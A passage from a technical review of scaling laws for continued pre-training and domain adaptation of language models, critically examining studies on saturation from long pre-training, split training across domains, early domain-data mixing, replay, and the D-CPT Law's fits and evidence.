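Liew and Kato looked for a point where a base with less earlier training overtakes one with more in model growth, where they stacked two copies of a trained model's layers to make one twice as deep and then continued training on web text. Small models grown from 15 to 30 million parameters showed a slight hint of this. After 18 billion second-stage tokens, the base with 0.3 billion tokens of earlier training reached a loss of 3.056 and the one with 9.2 billion reached 3.064, but after 28 billion tokens the order had reversed, and the differences were within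 or close to the noise. The results were clearer for models grown from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. After 148 billion tokens, the base with 74 billion tokens of earlier training had a loss 0.0083 lower than the one with 9 billion. After 258 billion tokens the gap had narrowed to 0.0043, with an error of up to 0.0016, but the curves had not crossed.

The last points also lay slightly above the fitted law. A version of the law that caps the useful amount of second-stage data halved the squared error on those points, and under that version any crossing would occur where noise would hide it. Longer general training may therefore stop helping without ever becoming harmful.

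Liew and Kato also compare adapted models with models trained from scratch. For model growth, they estimate that training a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch becomes more efficient when the base model was trained on more than about 13 trillion tokens and the second stage is equally long. The threshold is higher for smaller models. They make this estimate only for growth in the revised version of their paper, but in the first version they also extrapolated to domain training. They predicted that after about 300 billion tokens of code, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on code would overtake one adapted from a base trained on 10 trillion general tokens.

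No run tested that prediction, and the printed coefficients don't reproduce it. At 300 billion tokens they put the adapted model ahead of the one trained from scratch by 0.14. Changing α3 from 0.001 to 0.0015 brings the two almost level, so the prediction depends on a digit that the fit barely determines. In Meta's *Code Llama* comparison at the same size, the from-scratch model was still behind after 500 billion tokens, though the adapted model started from a less-trained base that had already seen some code. For domain text, the claim that training from scratch wins at several billion parameters is still an extrapolation.

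### Explanations for saturation

Liew and Kato looked inside the models for a cause. Only the length of the gradient, the vector that shows how each parameter should change to lower the loss, varied clearly with D1. This is a correlation, and its direction is unclear. According to a caption in their appendix, gradients are larger in overtrained models, but according to the text beside it, gradients shrink as D1 grows. Liew and Kato found no clear trend in parameter size or in how much the loss fluctuated during training. In a preliminary check, sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move, correlated weakly with D1.

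Their other explanation is a toy model in which the features of text that a model can learn form a tree, with deeper features harder to find. Each node has b branches, so there are b^d features at depth d. These share a probability of being needed that falls exponentially with depth, in proportion to e^(−λd). If all the features are ranked from most to least common, the k-th has a probability proportional to k^(−(1+α)), where α = λ/log b. The model learns a feature the first time it appears in the training data, and the loss is the total probability of the features that haven't yet appeared. For small α, this loss falls roughly as a power law, D^(−α).

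In such a tree, the depth reached by training grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. This could explain why log D1 appears in the law, since a long-trained base model has already learned the shallow features and the remaining ones are deep and rare. The toy model makes the formula less arbitrary but doesn't confirm it. Its exponential assumption comes from a theory of word frequencies, not from measurements of code or mathematics, and nobody has found the tree inside a trained network.

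### A law that takes tokens per parameter as an input

In *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025) asked whether adaptation runs on lightly trained base models could predict the results for a heavily trained one. They measured earlier training as P, the number of pre-training tokens per parameter. They trained models of 241 million to 8.1 billion parameters on English and Arabic first, then on French with 10, 25 or 50 percent replay. They fitted the laws at P = 15 and P = 31 and tested them at P = 279. For the largest model, that means over 2 trillion tokens, which is much closer to current practice than the training of Liew and Kato's base models.

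Their fullest law, with ρ for the replay fraction, is

L = E + A/N^α + B·ρ^ν/D2^β′ + C/ρ^γ + F/P^η

β′ = β·(1 − λ·P^ζ/(1 + P^ζ))

The F/P^η term lowers the floor as earlier training gets longer. The second line lets P change the exponent on domain data as well, but only within limits, because the fraction stays between zero and one. Goffinet and colleagues also fitted a version with only the floor term and a version with only the changing exponent. Their baseline was an earlier law with no term for P. These are the average errors on French loss at P = 279:

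| Law | Fitted at P = 15 and 31 | With 20 extra runs at P = 279 |
|---|---|---|
| No term for P | 3.43% | – |
| Floor only | 2.08% | 0.86% |
| Exponent only | 1.83% | 0.82% |
| Floor and exponent | 0.67% | 0.74% |

The extra measurements all came from the smallest model, so they took little compute. Adding them greatly improved the two simpler laws. It slightly raised the full law's average error but lowered its error on the robust measure used for fitting.

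An error of 0.67 percent after a ninefold jump in P is impressive, but it is limited evidence for the formula because the fit used only two values of P. These give two floors, too few to determine the floor's three unknowns, E, F and η, and two exponents, too few to determine β, λ and ζ. Many curves would fit the training points but differ at P = 279, so the forecast's accuracy depended partly on the constraints and the fitting procedure. A third value of P in the fit, or a second one in the test, would make the result much more convincing.

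This result doesn't clearly confirm saturation either. Goffinet and colleagues let ζ be positive or negative, and a negative value would make the exponent rise with earlier training, but their main results compare the laws' errors without giving the fitted value. The two laws also differ when earlier training is very long. In Liew and Kato's law, the exponent keeps falling and eventually reaches zero, whereas in Goffinet and colleagues' law it levels off. The ranking changed again on English and Arabic loss, where the floor-only law did best without the extra runs and the exponent-only law did best with them.

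Goffinet and colleagues then used the fitted curves for planning. They estimated the smallest amount of French training that would bring the 8.1-billion-parameter model to a loss of 1.8 while raising its English and Arabic loss by no more than 2 percent. The estimate was 8.9 tokens per parameter, about 72 billion tokens in all, with 34 percent replay. These figures come from the curves, not from a training run.

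### Long pre-training and forgetting

Springer, Goyal and colleagues give a stronger warning about long-trained base models in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open billion-parameter model, from different points in its pre-training and trained each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction training, however, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3 percent worse on an instruction-following test than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2 percent worse on several general benchmarks. It performed about as well as a version with half as much pre-training. They called this effect catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

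The released copies had different learning rates when training stopped, which could have caused the decline. So the researchers trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, decaying the learning rate to zero each time. They first added random noise to the trained models' parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise damaged its predictions on web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

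A simplified linear network shows why longer training can make a model worse after it is disturbed by noise. The network learns features in order of strength, strongest first, and learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But each new feature also makes the network more sensitive to noise, which adds about 2dγ²σ to the disturbed model's loss, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Once σ drops below 2dγ², learning another feature raises the disturbed model's loss while still lowering the base model's.

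The runs with a tuned learning rate matter most for domain adaptation. In these, Springer and colleagues chose the rate that gave the best result on the new task. With Python code and school mathematics, longer pre-training eventually raised the loss on web text after fine-tuning, but not the loss on the new domain. Domain performance got worse only in two classification tasks. The outcome depends on how quickly the best learning rate falls as pre-training gets longer. Neither loss gets worse if it falls fast. If it falls slowly, general ability declines, though the domain result can still improve.

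These results are compatible with saturation but don't replicate it. Liew and Kato found that domain loss falls more slowly from a long-trained base, Springer and colleagues found that such a base forgets more, and Goffinet and colleagues found that a term for earlier training makes forecasts more accurate. All three findings support including D1 in any law for the second stage. None shows that a longer-trained base ends with a higher loss on code or mathematics with a suitable learning rate, so someone who cares only about the domain has little reason yet to look for a less-trained model.

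How much earlier training a model can take before it learns new material more slowly seems to depend on its size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a law to the point at which their multilingual models began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, and found that the amount of earlier training needed to reach it grew as N^0.83, where N is the number of parameters. The law gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both figures agree with the OLMo results, but they are extrapolated from models with at most 314 million parameters, and slower learning of a new language isn't the same as lower benchmark scores after instruction training.

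In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to domain adaptation and gave every model a full learning-rate decay. They trained billion-parameter base models on 20 to 320 billion tokens, continued training each on 42 billion tokens of mathematics and 8 billion of replay, and then trained it on worked problems. Accuracy on mathematics, by majority vote over 16 attempts, rose from 8 percent to 15 percent as base training increased from 20 to 80 billion tokens, but reached only 17 percent at 320 billion. The base models' own scores levelled off over a similar range, so this plateau doesn't show whether the mathematics training became less effective. The plateau also shifted with model size. After 160 billion tokens of base training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 26 percent and the smaller one 14 percent, although the two had been about equal at 80 billion.

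The apparent effect of token count may partly reflect learning-rate decay. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined two released models whose developers had held the learning rate constant for most of training. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall. In one of the models, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning also rose sharply at that point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the decay drives overtraining more than the token count alone, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

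Learning-rate decay can't fully explain why longer-trained models are more fragile, because Springer and colleagues still found this difference in controlled runs where every small model's learning rate had decayed to zero. Decay also doesn't explain the slower gains on domain text, which Liew and Kato saw even in base models taken from before the decay. Most likely, sharpness governs how much a model forgets, and the shrinking exponent has at least one other cause.

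How the second stage begins also matters. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) compared an abrupt switch to instruction data with a gradual switch and with constant replay. The gradual switch and constant replay both reduced the damage from overtraining and kept strong results on the new task. Replay did not remove saturation in Liew and Kato's runs, which is another sign that saturation and damage from overtraining are distinct effects.

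Two base models with the same number of parameters (N) and pre-training tokens (D1) can respond differently to the same domain text. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that base models gain more from later training when they are pre-trained with stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. The gain is sometimes large enough that a base model with a worse pre-training loss performs better after the later training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that changes to the pre-training optimiser reduce later forgetting. Its tests include 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code. A coefficient for D1 fitted to one family of models partly reflects how its developers trained it, so a developer adapting a model from another family would need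 a few runs to recalibrate it.

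## Experiments that divide one budget between general and domain training

Someone who adapts a released model needs compute only for the second stage. A laboratory that runs both stages uses 6·N·(D1 + D2) of compute, so under a fixed budget each extra general token means one fewer domain token. In the experiments above, a longer general stage usually led to a better final model, but the extra general tokens did not reduce the number of domain tokens. When both stages share a budget, extra general tokens are worth including only if they lower the final domain loss by more than the same number of domain tokens would.

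The number of domains also matters. A laboratory that wants K specialised models can train one base model on D1 tokens, make K copies and continue training each copy on D2 tokens from a different domain. The total is D1 + K·D2 tokens, so the general stage adds only D1/K tokens per domain.

### One general stage shared by sixteen domains

Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple studied this arrangement, which they call split model training, in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*. They sorted a web corpus into 16 roughly equal clusters of similar documents and treated each cluster as a domain. They trained models of 100 million to 2.7 billion parameters on the whole corpus, copied them at various points in training and continued training each copy on one cluster. When the models are used, a router reads the start of a document and picks the model trained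 on the closest cluster.

Because the clusters are parts of the general corpus, splitting doesn't give a model any more text from its own domain. The shared stage contains D1/16 tokens of each domain and the copy's second stage adds D2, which together make up a sixteenth of the total budget. A single model trained on the whole budget would get the same amount from each domain. Any gain therefore comes from leaving the other fifteen domains out of each copy's second stage.

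An experiment with invented phone books shows why that could help. Seto and colleagues trained a 12.9-million-parameter model to memorise two sets of 80,000 names and numbers. When the sets differed and training time was short, accuracy was highest if 20 to 40 percent of the compute went to the shared stage. A single model trained on both sets throughout could not memorise every entry. When the two sets were identical, accuracy was highest if all training was shared. Pairs of web clusters gave similar results with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Models trained on the most similar pair did better with more shared training, while those trained on the other pairs mostly did better with less.

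The loss law has a term for this limited capacity:

L = E0 + EΔ + A/(D2^α1 + c·D1^α2) + B/N^κ

EΔ = E_p · 1/(1 + (N/N_s)^γ1) · 1/(1 + (D2/D_s)^γ2)

E0 is the irreducible loss on the domain, and B/N^κ is the usual model-size term. EΔ is an extra floor for models that have had little or no domain training. General text alone cannot remove it, but it shrinks as the model gets larger or sees more domain text. N_s and D_s set the scale at which it shrinks, and γ1 and γ2 set how abruptly. In the data term, c·D1^α2 adds the contribution of general tokens to that of domain tokens, so the loss stays finite when D2 is zero, unlike in Liew and Kato's saturation law.

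The data term in Seto and colleagues' law also suggests that saturation may fade as domain training continues. On logarithmic axes, the term's slope in D2 is α1 multiplied by D2^α1/(D2^α1 + c·D1^α2). The slope is shallow at first for a long-trained base model because the general tokens dominate the sum, but it climbs back towards α1 as domain tokens accumulate. In Liew and Kato's law, the slope stays low permanently. Seto and colleagues fitted both laws to their data, and their own explained more of the variation in held-out losses, 93 against 91 percent in the hardest comparison and 98 against 95 percent in the other two. Their law has twelve coefficients and Liew and Kato's has seven, although extra coefficients don't guarantee a better fit to held-out data. The domain stages in the fit ran for at most about 30 billion tokens, too few to show clearly whether the slope recovers.

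To test extrapolation, Seto and colleagues held out the largest models and then also the longer training runs. These are the average absolute errors for the cluster on which they based their main analysis, and for one other:

| Runs used for the fit | Runs predicted | Main cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models up to 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters | 0.012 | 0.009 |
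| Same sizes, shorter general stages only | All others | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Same sizes, both stages shorter | All others | 0.023 | 0.022 |

The last fit used 156 measurements to predict 640. Separate fits for all 16 clusters at 1.3 billion parameters had an average error of just 0.002, but they tested only longer domain training at that one model size. In the first row, model size also increases only about twofold.

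The errors look small next to the gains from splitting. Seto and colleagues compared split models of 1.3 billion parameters with a general model of the same size trained on 720 billion tokens, the same total budget. Their perplexities, converted to losses, give the split models an advantage of 0.17 on legal text, 0.10 on scientific papers, 0.09 on both program code and biomedical papers, and 0.04 on mathematics problems.

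### When to stop general training

Suppose the base model has had D1 tokens and the laboratory can afford a few more. It can spend them all on general text, which helps every domain, or give each domain a K-th of them. Splitting begins to pay when

K·∂L/∂D1 = ∂L/∂D2, evaluated at D2 = 0

With 16 domains, a domain token has to lower its domain's loss 16 times as much as a general token would. Larger models reach this point later because they can learn from more general text before their capacity limits them.

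The fitted law is not well suited to this calculation. If α1 is below one, the slope of D2^α1 is infinite at zero, so the first few domain tokens appear extremely valuable and splitting the budget would help immediately. The reported threshold presumably depends on the size of the first step considered, or on an exponent of exactly one, the cap Seto and colleagues set when fitting single model sizes. Their estimates of the best overall allocation are more trustworthy because they come from comparing complete training plans.

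A laboratory with a large budget shouldn't split at the first moment when splitting pays. As the total grows, the best general stage gets longer in tokens but takes up a smaller share of the budget. Model size matters as well. With compute equal to that of training a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, the law recommended these plans:

| Model size | Total tokens | General stage | General share | Tokens per domain copy |
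|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 720 billion | 340 billion | 47% | 24 billion |
| 2.7 billion | about 350 billion | 220 billion | 63% | 8 billion |

The first stage's share of the budget may also fall when the later stage is something other than domain training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a falling share when the later stage is reinforcement learning, though only within the range of compute it measured.

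In runs of the 1.3-billion-parameter model with 120 to 360 billion tokens, performance peaked near the predicted split. Splitting from the start was much worse than never splitting. Predicted loss is fairly flat near the optimum, with a noticeable range of allocations within 0.005 of the lowest value. That difference is smaller than the law's own error, so the figure of 340 billion is only approximate, but a moderate mistake in the allocation raises the loss only slightly.

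Seto and colleagues also report that general training would need up to 50 times as much data to match the loss of the best split. No run in the study went beyond 720 billion tokens, so at a large budget this factor must be extrapolated from the law. The law also assumes that, at any given model size, general training has a higher minimum loss than split training. As the loss of the split models approaches that minimum, the factor must grow without limit, even if the difference in loss is small.

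The benchmark results are more modest. Averaged over eight question-answering tests, the split 1.3-billion-parameter models scored 64.3 percent, compared with 62.3 percent for a general model of the same size trained with the same compute. A general model with twice the parameters, also trained with that compute, scored about as well as the split models. But the split approach requires storing 16 copies of the model, or 21 billion parameters in all. Keeping only two models per test lowered the average by up to one point, and using one fixed pair for every test lowered it by two or three.

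The choice of domains limits how widely the law applies. General training could easily help in these experiments because each domain supplied a sixteenth of the general corpus. A hospital's clinical notes or a bank's internal reports may have almost no counterpart on the web, so c and α2 could be quite different for them. All the runs also used a constant learning rate, whereas most released models were trained with learning rate decay.

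### A single domain

With only one target domain, no other domain shares the compute spent on general training. Seto and colleagues assume, without testing it, that one should then train on the target domain for as long as data is available. Their formula gives a slightly different answer. If α2 is below one, the best plan always includes some general text, because the first general tokens are just as disproportionately valuable as the first domain tokens. This may be an artefact of adding the two powers.

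In practice, domain data usually runs out before the training budget does. At the standard 20 tokens per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would need 140 billion domain tokens, and few fields have that much text. The useful question for a single domain is therefore whether to keep a small corpus for the end of training or mix it into general training from the start and repeat it.

### Mixing a small corpus in from the start

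*The Finetuner's Fallacy* argues for mixing early. It comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and ends its summary of the work with an invitation to book a call. The company has a commercial interest in concluding that the choice of pre-training data matters, so its comparisons deserve a close look.

The researchers trained billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, mostly general text. The three domain corpora covered chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs, and each had about 300 million tokens. In separate runs, one of these corpora supplied between 0.1 and 5 percent of the pre-training tokens. At 5 percent, the corpus was repeated about 33 times. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the same domain corpus. The baseline had no domain text mixed in before fine-tuning, but they tuned its learning rate and let it repeat the corpus until its test loss stopped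 improving.

| Domain | Reduction in final domain loss | Saving in pre-training tokens | Share of gap to 3-billion model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |

The token saving is the factor by which early mixing reduced the pre-training tokens needed to match the baseline's best result. The last column compares a 1-billion-parameter model trained on domain text early with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on none until fine-tuning. A value above 100 percent means the smaller model performed better.

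That column is easy to misread because the gaps themselves are small. Dividing the loss reduction by the share of the gap closed puts the gap at roughly 3.5 percent of the loss for chemistry, 2.5 percent for music and 1.1 percent for proofs. The proofs result is striking largely because tripling the model's size had reduced the loss so little. In its summary of this result, DatologyAI claims that the small model "outright beats the 3B model by 33%", but its loss is only about 0.4 percent lower.

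The gain from early mixing grew with model size between 300 million and 3 billion parameters, and also when the general corpus contained less related text. In a separate translation experiment, cutting the Japanese share of the general text from 10 to 0.1 percent raised the gain from about 2 to 5 percent. When the domain corpus had only 30 million tokens, though, repeating it over a long run did too much damage, and mixing it into the last 20 billion tokens worked better.

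The title refers to the belief that fine-tuning an existing model is the cheapest option. A small specialised model costs more to train but less to run, and the researchers estimate that it becomes cheaper overall after about one trillion tokens of use. If only operations are counted, it breaks even earlier, at 300 billion tokens, because training a billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^21 operations and running it saves about 4 × 10^9 per token compared with the larger model. Only a very heavily used service would reach either figure.

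A larger weakness of the comparison is that the 3-billion-parameter baseline was trained on only 200 billion tokens. As Seto and colleagues note, many of the best released models, including small ones, were trained on 4 to 30 trillion. An organisation that trains its own model on 200 billion tokens gives up that extra general training, and the experiments do not measure what it would lose.

### A law for overfitting

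Ordinary scaling laws can't describe these runs, because with enough repetition the domain loss on unseen text starts to rise. The DatologyAI researchers treat this loss as the sum of two parts, the loss on the training text and the gap between the test and training losses:

L_test = A·T^(−p) + C + G·T^q

T is the number of pre-training tokens. The first two terms give the domain training loss, which falls towards C. The last term is the gap, which grows as the model memorises its examples. The exponent q stayed below one, so overfitting grew more slowly than the token count. C, G and both exponents depend on the domain share of the pre-training text. Each exponent is a weighted average of a value for general tokens and a value for domain tokens.

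Setting the derivative to zero gives the point at which further pre-training begins to hurt:

T* = (p·A/(q·G))^(1/(p+q))

In the music runs, this point came earlier when the domain share was higher. A 10 percent share worked best below 30 billion tokens, but by 50 to 70 billion tokens its loss was rising. A 5 percent share was best for a while after that, and a 2 percent share was best beyond about 240 billion tokens. The best mixture for a short pilot run would therefore contain too much domain data for a long run.

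The researchers predicted the loss after fine-tuning by subtracting a separate power law for the improvement from fine-tuning. Fits to mixtures of up to 5 percent reproduced the whole curve for the 10 percent mixture, including the upturn. Fits to the first 120 billion tokens predicted that the 2 percent mixture would overtake the 5 percent one at around 280 billion, roughly in line with the longer runs.

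When data is repeated, domain loss fails the test of form if that test requires a single falling power law, but a sum of two powers can still extrapolate. The evidence is fairly thin. The pre-training part alone has twelve coefficients, the researchers chose some of its functions after inspecting the same curves, and both forecasts are for music. Doubling the domain share or the number of tokens is also a much smaller step than forecasts for large models usually require.

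### Early exposure or more exposure?

The models with early domain text had also seen that text many more times, so timing was not the only difference. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) separated timing from repetition in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pre-trained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens, including at most one pass of a music corpus. When they then trained every model on music until it stopped improving, the early pass made almost no difference to the music loss.

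They also ran a version in which every model saw the music corpus exactly once, split differently between the two stages. The more of the corpus they moved into pre-training, the higher the music loss was at the end of the second stage. But when they then trained the models on chemistry, those with early exposure forgot less about music. This suggests that DatologyAI's gains in domain loss came mostly from repeating the domain data many times in diluted form, and that early exposure by itself mainly reduces how much a model forgets during later training.

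*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) reports a stronger effect of timing in 128-billion-token runs. Some models trained on a mixture with 20 percent code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards, and others switched to pure code at 83 billion. After fine-tuning on Python, the 160-million-parameter model with the early mixture reached a loss of 2.13, compared with 2.22 for the late switch and 2.31 with no code stage. The early mixture did better with about 23 billion code tokens, roughly half the 45 billion in the late switch.

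Raising the code share didn't make up for a late start. A mixture with 80 percent code worked best when introduced near the beginning of training, but it did worse than one with 10 percent when introduced at 105 billion tokens or later. Liu and colleagues suggest that models lose their ability to adapt as training proceeds. But their learning rate followed a cosine curve, and if it ended at zero, it would have been at about 8 percent of its peak by 105 billion tokens. Late mixtures may do badly because the learning rate is too low to change the model much, in which case a developer could fix the problem by raising the rate again.

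### Starting from a finished model

Someone who downloads a model can't choose D1 or add domain text to its pre-training. Split training still helps explain why the model's long general stage suits them. A released base model is an extreme case of a shared stage, used by thousands of people instead of 16 domains, and under the splitting condition the amount of general training should increase as K rises. A plan can account for this earlier training by expressing it as an equivalent amount of compute on the target domain. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) does this to choose the learning rate and batch size.

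In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) measured how much is lost when domain data comes late. They used small models of 150 million parameters, with 4 million domain tokens and a fixed total of 4 billion tokens. They expressed each improvement as a multiplier, which is how many times more domain data the weaker method would need to match the better one. The first column below shows the gain from replacing ordinary fine-tuning of a finished model with a single learning-rate schedule across both stages, so that the domain data arrives during the final decay. The other two columns show further gains over that single schedule.

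| Target text | Single schedule | Adding replay | Best plan, with early domain text allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 9.92 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 6.37 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 2.77 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

Changing only the last stage achieved all of the further gain for code and, on a logarithmic scale, 67 percent of it for mathematics and 46 percent for instructions. Omitting the early exposure is therefore equivalent to reducing the mathematics data by a factor of 1.3 and the instruction data by a factor of 2.3. Omitting the single schedule is equivalent to a larger reduction in all three cases.

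If that holds for larger models, a finished model is handicapped mainly by its decayed learning rate and less by its lack of early domain text. Starting from a checkpoint saved before the decay would then remove much of the handicap, and Kotha and Liang ask developers to release such checkpoints. Replay still helps where none exists. With Llama 3.1 models of 8 billion parameters, it raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percent on web navigation, and by up to 2 percent on Basque questions after continual pre-training on 200 million Basque tokens. Kotha and Liang did not hold compute fixed in these larger tests, so the replayed text required extra compute.

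## Laws fitted on released models trained on mixed data

Someone who adapts a finished model still has to choose its size (N), the number of further training tokens (D2) and the domain share (r). To see how these choices affect the loss, researchers take models of several sizes, continue training each one at many domain shares, and fit a single formula to all the results. Without models trained from scratch for comparison, they can't measure how much the general training contributes, but they can still test the formula's form and how well it extrapolates.

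### The D-CPT Law

Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, used three models from Alibaba's open Qwen1.5 family, with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters. They continued training each on six domains (code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine) at nine domain shares from 0 to 1. The rest of each mixture came from Dolma, an open general corpus. They fitted the domain loss with

L = E + A/N^α + B·r^η/D2^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

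The first two terms are the same as in the Chinchilla law. The last term is a penalty for diluting the domain text. It depends only on the domain share r, so further training does not remove it (C here is a fitted coefficient, not a compute budget). The small constant ε, usually near 0.1, keeps the penalty finite when r is zero.

The third term is the loss that more training can still remove, and the factor r^η makes it largest when all the text comes from the domain. Its slope in D2 is −βB·r^η/D2^(β+1), so each extra token lowers the loss more when the mixture contains more domain text. Que and colleagues required η to exceed one, which means that halving the domain share more than halves the loss reduction from the next token. They also required C to be large enough that the predicted domain loss falls as r rises for any D2 above 0.13 billion tokens.

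With a fixed share r₀, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla form:

L = E₀ + A/N^α + B₀/D2^β, where E₀ = E + C/(r₀ + ε)^γ and B₀ = B·r₀^η

For domain-only training, r₀ is 1, so B₀ is B and the floor is E + C/(1 + ε)^γ. The formula assumes that the domain share changes the floor and one coefficient but neither exponent, so a good fit can't show that the exponents match those of from-scratch training. Que and colleagues checked the reduced form on code at a domain share of one half. It explained 99 percent of the variation in domain loss, compared with 89 percent for the older formula of Kaplan and colleagues.

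General-text loss follows the same formula, with its own coefficients and 1 − r in place of r. Together, the two fits describe the trade-off between learning the domain and forgetting general text.

### How long were the runs?

The first version of *D-CPT Law* gives the length of each training run as 20,000 steps. At the stated 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, that is only 2.6 billion tokens, although the same version gives a range of up to 26 billion. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, corrects the figure to 200,000 steps, or 26.2 billion tokens.

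The reported computing time supports the correction. About 160 runs of that length would need roughly 5 × 10^22 operations. Que and colleagues report 150,000 hours on A100 chips, which implies around 30 percent of the chip's peak speed, a normal rate for training. Runs a tenth as long would imply about 3 percent. (Their hyperparameter table lists four rounds of gradient accumulation, which could mean 256 sequences per update, but counting tokens that way would require the chips to run faster than their peak.)

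### What the fits show

Que and colleagues measured accuracy mainly with R², the fraction of the variation in loss that the formula explains. These are the averages over the six domains:

| Data held out of the fit | R² for general loss | R² for domain loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| One model size | 0.971 | 0.952 |
| A third of the training measurements | 0.987 | 0.913 |
| Two of the nine shares | 0.996 | 0.972 |

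The main claim of an R² above 0.97 holds for the averages but not for medicine, where the domain fit reached 0.958. This may be because the medical text was in Chinese and most of the other text was in English.

The evidence that share and token count interact is weaker for domain loss than for general loss. Que and colleagues showed the interaction in general-loss measurements from the 1.8-billion-parameter model. For domain loss, removing the factor r^η lowers the average R² only from 0.980 to 0.977. On the held-out training measurements for mathematics, the formula had an R² of 0.96 without this factor and 0.84 with it. A third version, in which r appears in exponential instead of power terms, reached 0.978 on the full data. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) favours an exponential effect of the replay share, but the exponential and power forms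 fit the D-CPT data almost equally well.

One alternative law clearly failed, with an R² of 0.83 on a held-out model size. It represented the data by the number of domain tokens, r·D2, plus a constant for the general text. A mixture therefore can't be described by its number of domain tokens alone.

The test on a held-out model size is less demanding than it seems. With only three sizes, holding out the middle one tests interpolation, and holding out the smallest tests extrapolation to a smaller model, when most users need to predict a larger one. Only holding out the largest, which means extrapolating from 1.8 to 4 billion parameters, resembles a forecast, and its result is reported only as part of an average. Two sizes also can't determine the three unknowns E, A and α, so their fitted values depend partly on the fitting procedure. Even with all three sizes, a good fit is weak evidence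 that loss follows a power law in N. Que and colleagues also checked the formula on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that it predicted well, but they report this only for general loss in one mixture with 80 percent code.

Released models differ in more than size. Their developers may have changed the amount or quality of training data, or the learning rate, between one model and the next. The law has no term for these differences, so the size term, A/N^α, also captures their effects. If the 4-billion-parameter model had unusually good general pre-training, the fit would attribute the improvement to its size and predict too low a loss for a larger model with ordinary training.

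The number of measurements also overstates the amount of independent evidence. For each domain, Que and colleagues recorded the loss 200 times in each of 27 runs, giving 5,400 values. The fit was just as good when they kept only 45 values from each run, as one would expect if neighbouring values carry nearly the same information.

All the values from a run also share one learning-rate schedule, a cosine decay from 3 × 10^−5 over the whole run. If it ends at zero, the rate at 5 billion tokens is still about 91 percent of its peak. A run planned to stop there would already have lowered its rate and would probably have a lower loss. The fitted β therefore describes how loss changes during a 26-billion-token run, which isn't quite the effect of choosing a larger D2. Using one peak rate for every model size adds another distortion. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued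 Pre-training* notes in its survey of earlier work that the best rate varies with model size and data volume.

A constant learning rate makes checkpoints easier to compare. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used one for a different kind of second stage, in which models learn to handle longer texts. A law fitted on smaller models predicted the whole training curve of a model with about 0.8 billion parameters, up to 100 billion tokens, which was over eight times the largest long-context budget in the fit. The experiment varied the length of both stages, so the result is encouraging for extrapolation in D2 but doesn't show that a law can leave out D1.

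### Choosing a domain share

The first use Que and colleagues propose is to choose the share of domain data, r, that gives the lowest domain loss within a limit on forgetting. As r rises, domain loss falls and general loss rises, so the best choice is the largest r that stays within the limit.

In their example, they train the 1.8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of mixed chemistry and general text. Its general loss starts at 2.8602. With a permitted rise of 3 percent, it may reach 2.946. Solving the general-loss formula for that value gives a domain share of 0.924, with a predicted domain loss of 1.728. They then measured the losses at several shares:

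| Domain share | General loss | Domain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.905 | 1.732 |
| 0.924 | 2.945 | 1.729 |
| 0.94 | 2.985 | 1.727 |
| 1.00 | 3.467 | 1.722 |

The forecast was accurate to within 0.002 on both losses. The model size, token count and share all lay within the range of the experiments, so this was an interpolation, but interpolation is enough to replace a search over many shares. The table also shows that removing the last 7.6 percent of general text, so that the model trained only on domain text, lowered the domain loss by just 0.007 and raised the general loss by 0.52.

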